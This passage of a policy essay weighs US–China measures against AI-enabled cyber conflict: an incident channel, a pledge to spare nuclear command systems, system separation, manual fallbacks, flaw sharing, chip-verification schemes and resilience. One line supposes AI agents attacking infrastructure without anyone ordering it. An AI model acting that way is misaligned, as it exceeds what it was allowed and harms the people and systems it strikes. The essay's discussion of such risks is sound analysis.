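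The two governments could make the channel more likely to work if, in advance, they defined an incident, put technical staff at both ends, and agreed which records a caller should hand over. They could also use it for minor incidents, so that each side had some experience of the other telling the truth. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in the Straits Times, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model or a market crash as well as an intrusion. If the definition is very broad, an urgent warning could be missed among routine complaints.

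### A pledge not to attack nuclear command by cyber means

Some proposals would go further and restrain the attacker. The most direct is a pledge by nuclear-armed states not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing dangerous military activities is a partial precedent. Each country agreed to keep its forces from interfering with the other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. The agreement applied in peacetime to forces operating near each other.

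A state would be tempted to break a cyber pledge by planting hidden access in peacetime and regarding it as only spying. Such a pledge is hard to verify because no inspector can prove that a network is clean, and no government would let a rival's inspectors look. Suppose a defender has a 20% chance each year of finding any one intrusion, independent of the others. A single well-placed intrusion then has an 80% chance of lasting the year, but if a rival plants five, the defender has about a 67% chance of finding at least one. Breaking the pledge on a large scale would therefore be riskier than breaking it on a small scale, though a small breach might be enough to disable a system the pledge was meant to protect.

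Because of entanglement, the parties would also have to say which systems the pledge covers, and a full list would show an attacker what to target. They could start with systems everyone already knows about, such as early-warning satellites and their ground stations.

The best argument for a pledge to stay out of rivals' command systems is that a cautious state would give up very little by making it. Lindsay's analysis suggests that most states could not reliably disable those systems anyway. A pledge would also give officers and lawyers grounds to object to a risky operation, and leaders would have to approve any exception themselves. But if both sides had made the pledge, a government that found an intruder would have more reason to think that war was coming.

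### Separating nuclear from conventional systems

Separation would make such a pledge easier to keep, because an attacker that knew which networks were nuclear could avoid them. Schneider points out that separation could also give an attacker a clearer target.

It is mainly the defender who would be tempted to cheat. A state that had declared a satellite nuclear-only could secretly send conventional orders through it, so that the declaration also protected its conventional operations. A rival could watch the satellite but could not read its encrypted traffic. If the rival suspected cheating during a war, the declaration might no longer protect the satellite, even for nuclear use.

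The case for separation is strongest for new equipment, since rebuilding existing networks would be slow and expensive. A state designing new warning satellites could leave off the equipment for guiding conventional attacks. The satellites would be less useful militarily, but the state could do this without anyone's agreement, and its rival would have one less reason to blind them.

### Manual fallbacks

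A manual fallback lets people keep a service running when its computers fail. Companies have little reason to fake one, because doing so would mainly endanger themselves and their customers. They are more likely to neglect it, since trained crews and hand-operated switches cost money every year and look wasteful until something goes wrong.

Suppose a power company has 300 substations to visit and a crew needs 1.5 hours for each, including travel. Twenty crews could finish in 22.5 hours. If the company had kept only five crews because of automation, they would need 90 hours. Regulators can check this response time more easily than most cyber defences, by ordering an exercise without notice and timing it.

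Manual methods suit power networks better than missile warning. A country can survive a 22-hour blackout, serious as it is, but a courier could not deliver a launch order before an incoming missile landed. For nuclear forces, manual methods help mainly where retaliation can wait, as it can for submarines at sea. Their great advantage is that rivals have no reason to feel threatened by them.

### Shared defensive findings

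Governments could also tell each other about flaws that their AI systems find in widely used software. American and Chinese organisations run many of the same programs, so one repair can protect both countries. Once both have installed it, neither can use the flaw against the other.

Each government would be tempted to share the software flaws it did not need and keep the best for its own attacks. Its rival could not detect this, because it would not know which flaws the government had found but not reported. Sharing is also risky because power companies often install updates slowly, and a government warned of a flaw could exploit it before they do.

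Keeping flaws secret also carries a risk, which grows if AI makes them easier to find. Suppose a state keeps secret ten flaws that also exist in its own networks, and its rival has a 15% chance of discovering each one this year. If these chances are independent, the rival has about an 80% chance of finding at least one. This gives even a selfish government some reason to have flaws repaired. Reporting them to the software's maker is usually simpler than reporting them to a rival, and the rival gets the repair anyway.

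Exchanging test methods, which Bessent expected from the November dialogue, would be a more modest step. Two laboratories that used the same test for unauthorised behaviour could compare results without revealing any flaws. But a model's owner can also use a good test of what the model can attack to make it better at attacking.

### Checks on AI chips

Hardware checks are meant to verify limits on AI development, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. One kind estimates a chip's location by having a trusted computer send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 km away.

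Another kind records what the chip has been doing. The developer saves sealed records at intervals during training, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the steps to see whether they get the same results. If 1% of the recorded steps were false, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one by checking 100 steps, and a 95% chance by checking 300.

These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. A state could cheat by using smuggled or undeclared chips, or by making its own. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply. A check built into American chips would therefore cover a shrinking part of China's AI industry, unless China agreed to build a similar check into its own chips.

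China also has reason to distrust the idea. In July 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. If a check included a remote off switch, it could itself be used to disable a rival's systems. A check that only kept records would be safer, provided both sides could inspect its design.

The strongest argument for chip checks is that they could help enforce a limit on very large training runs, which need many chips and a great deal of electricity. The checks could make dangerous projects easier to detect, and so reduce the fear behind arguments for sabotage. They would do much less to control the use of a finished model. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardened cyber range used far too little computing power for an inspector to notice.

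### Resilience without a rival's consent

All the agreements above depend partly on a rival's honesty. Many people conclude that a state should spend its effort on systems that can survive an attack, whatever anyone has promised. Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller make versions of this argument for AI projects, and it applies at least as well to power grids and warning networks. Backups protect against criminals, small states that have signed nothing, AI agents that nobody ordered to attack, and ordinary faults.

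Suppose a state faces a 10% chance of an attack on its warning network over the next decade, and would lose 100 units if it happened. Its expected loss is 10. A pledge that cut the chance of attack by a quarter would reduce the expected loss to 7.5, backups that halved the damage would reduce it to 5, and both together would reduce it to 3.75. With these illustrative figures, the backups reduce the expected loss by twice as much as the pledge, and the state can verify them itself. The pledge would be more effective than the backups only if it cut the chance of attack by more than half, which is unlikely if nobody can verify compliance.

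The calculation leaves out some limits of resilience. Resilience takes years to build, and a poor country may not be able to afford it. Some forms alarm rivals, as a defence of cities did in the 1960s. Having a spare radio link also does not help a government determine whether the fault in its main one was an accident. The 1971 agreement and the AI incident channel are meant to help with that.

A state needs both backups and notification because they serve different purposes. A promise not to attack is the least useful of the three on its own, but backups make it more believable. If cutting one communication link would achieve almost nothing, a rival gives up very little by promising not to cut it.
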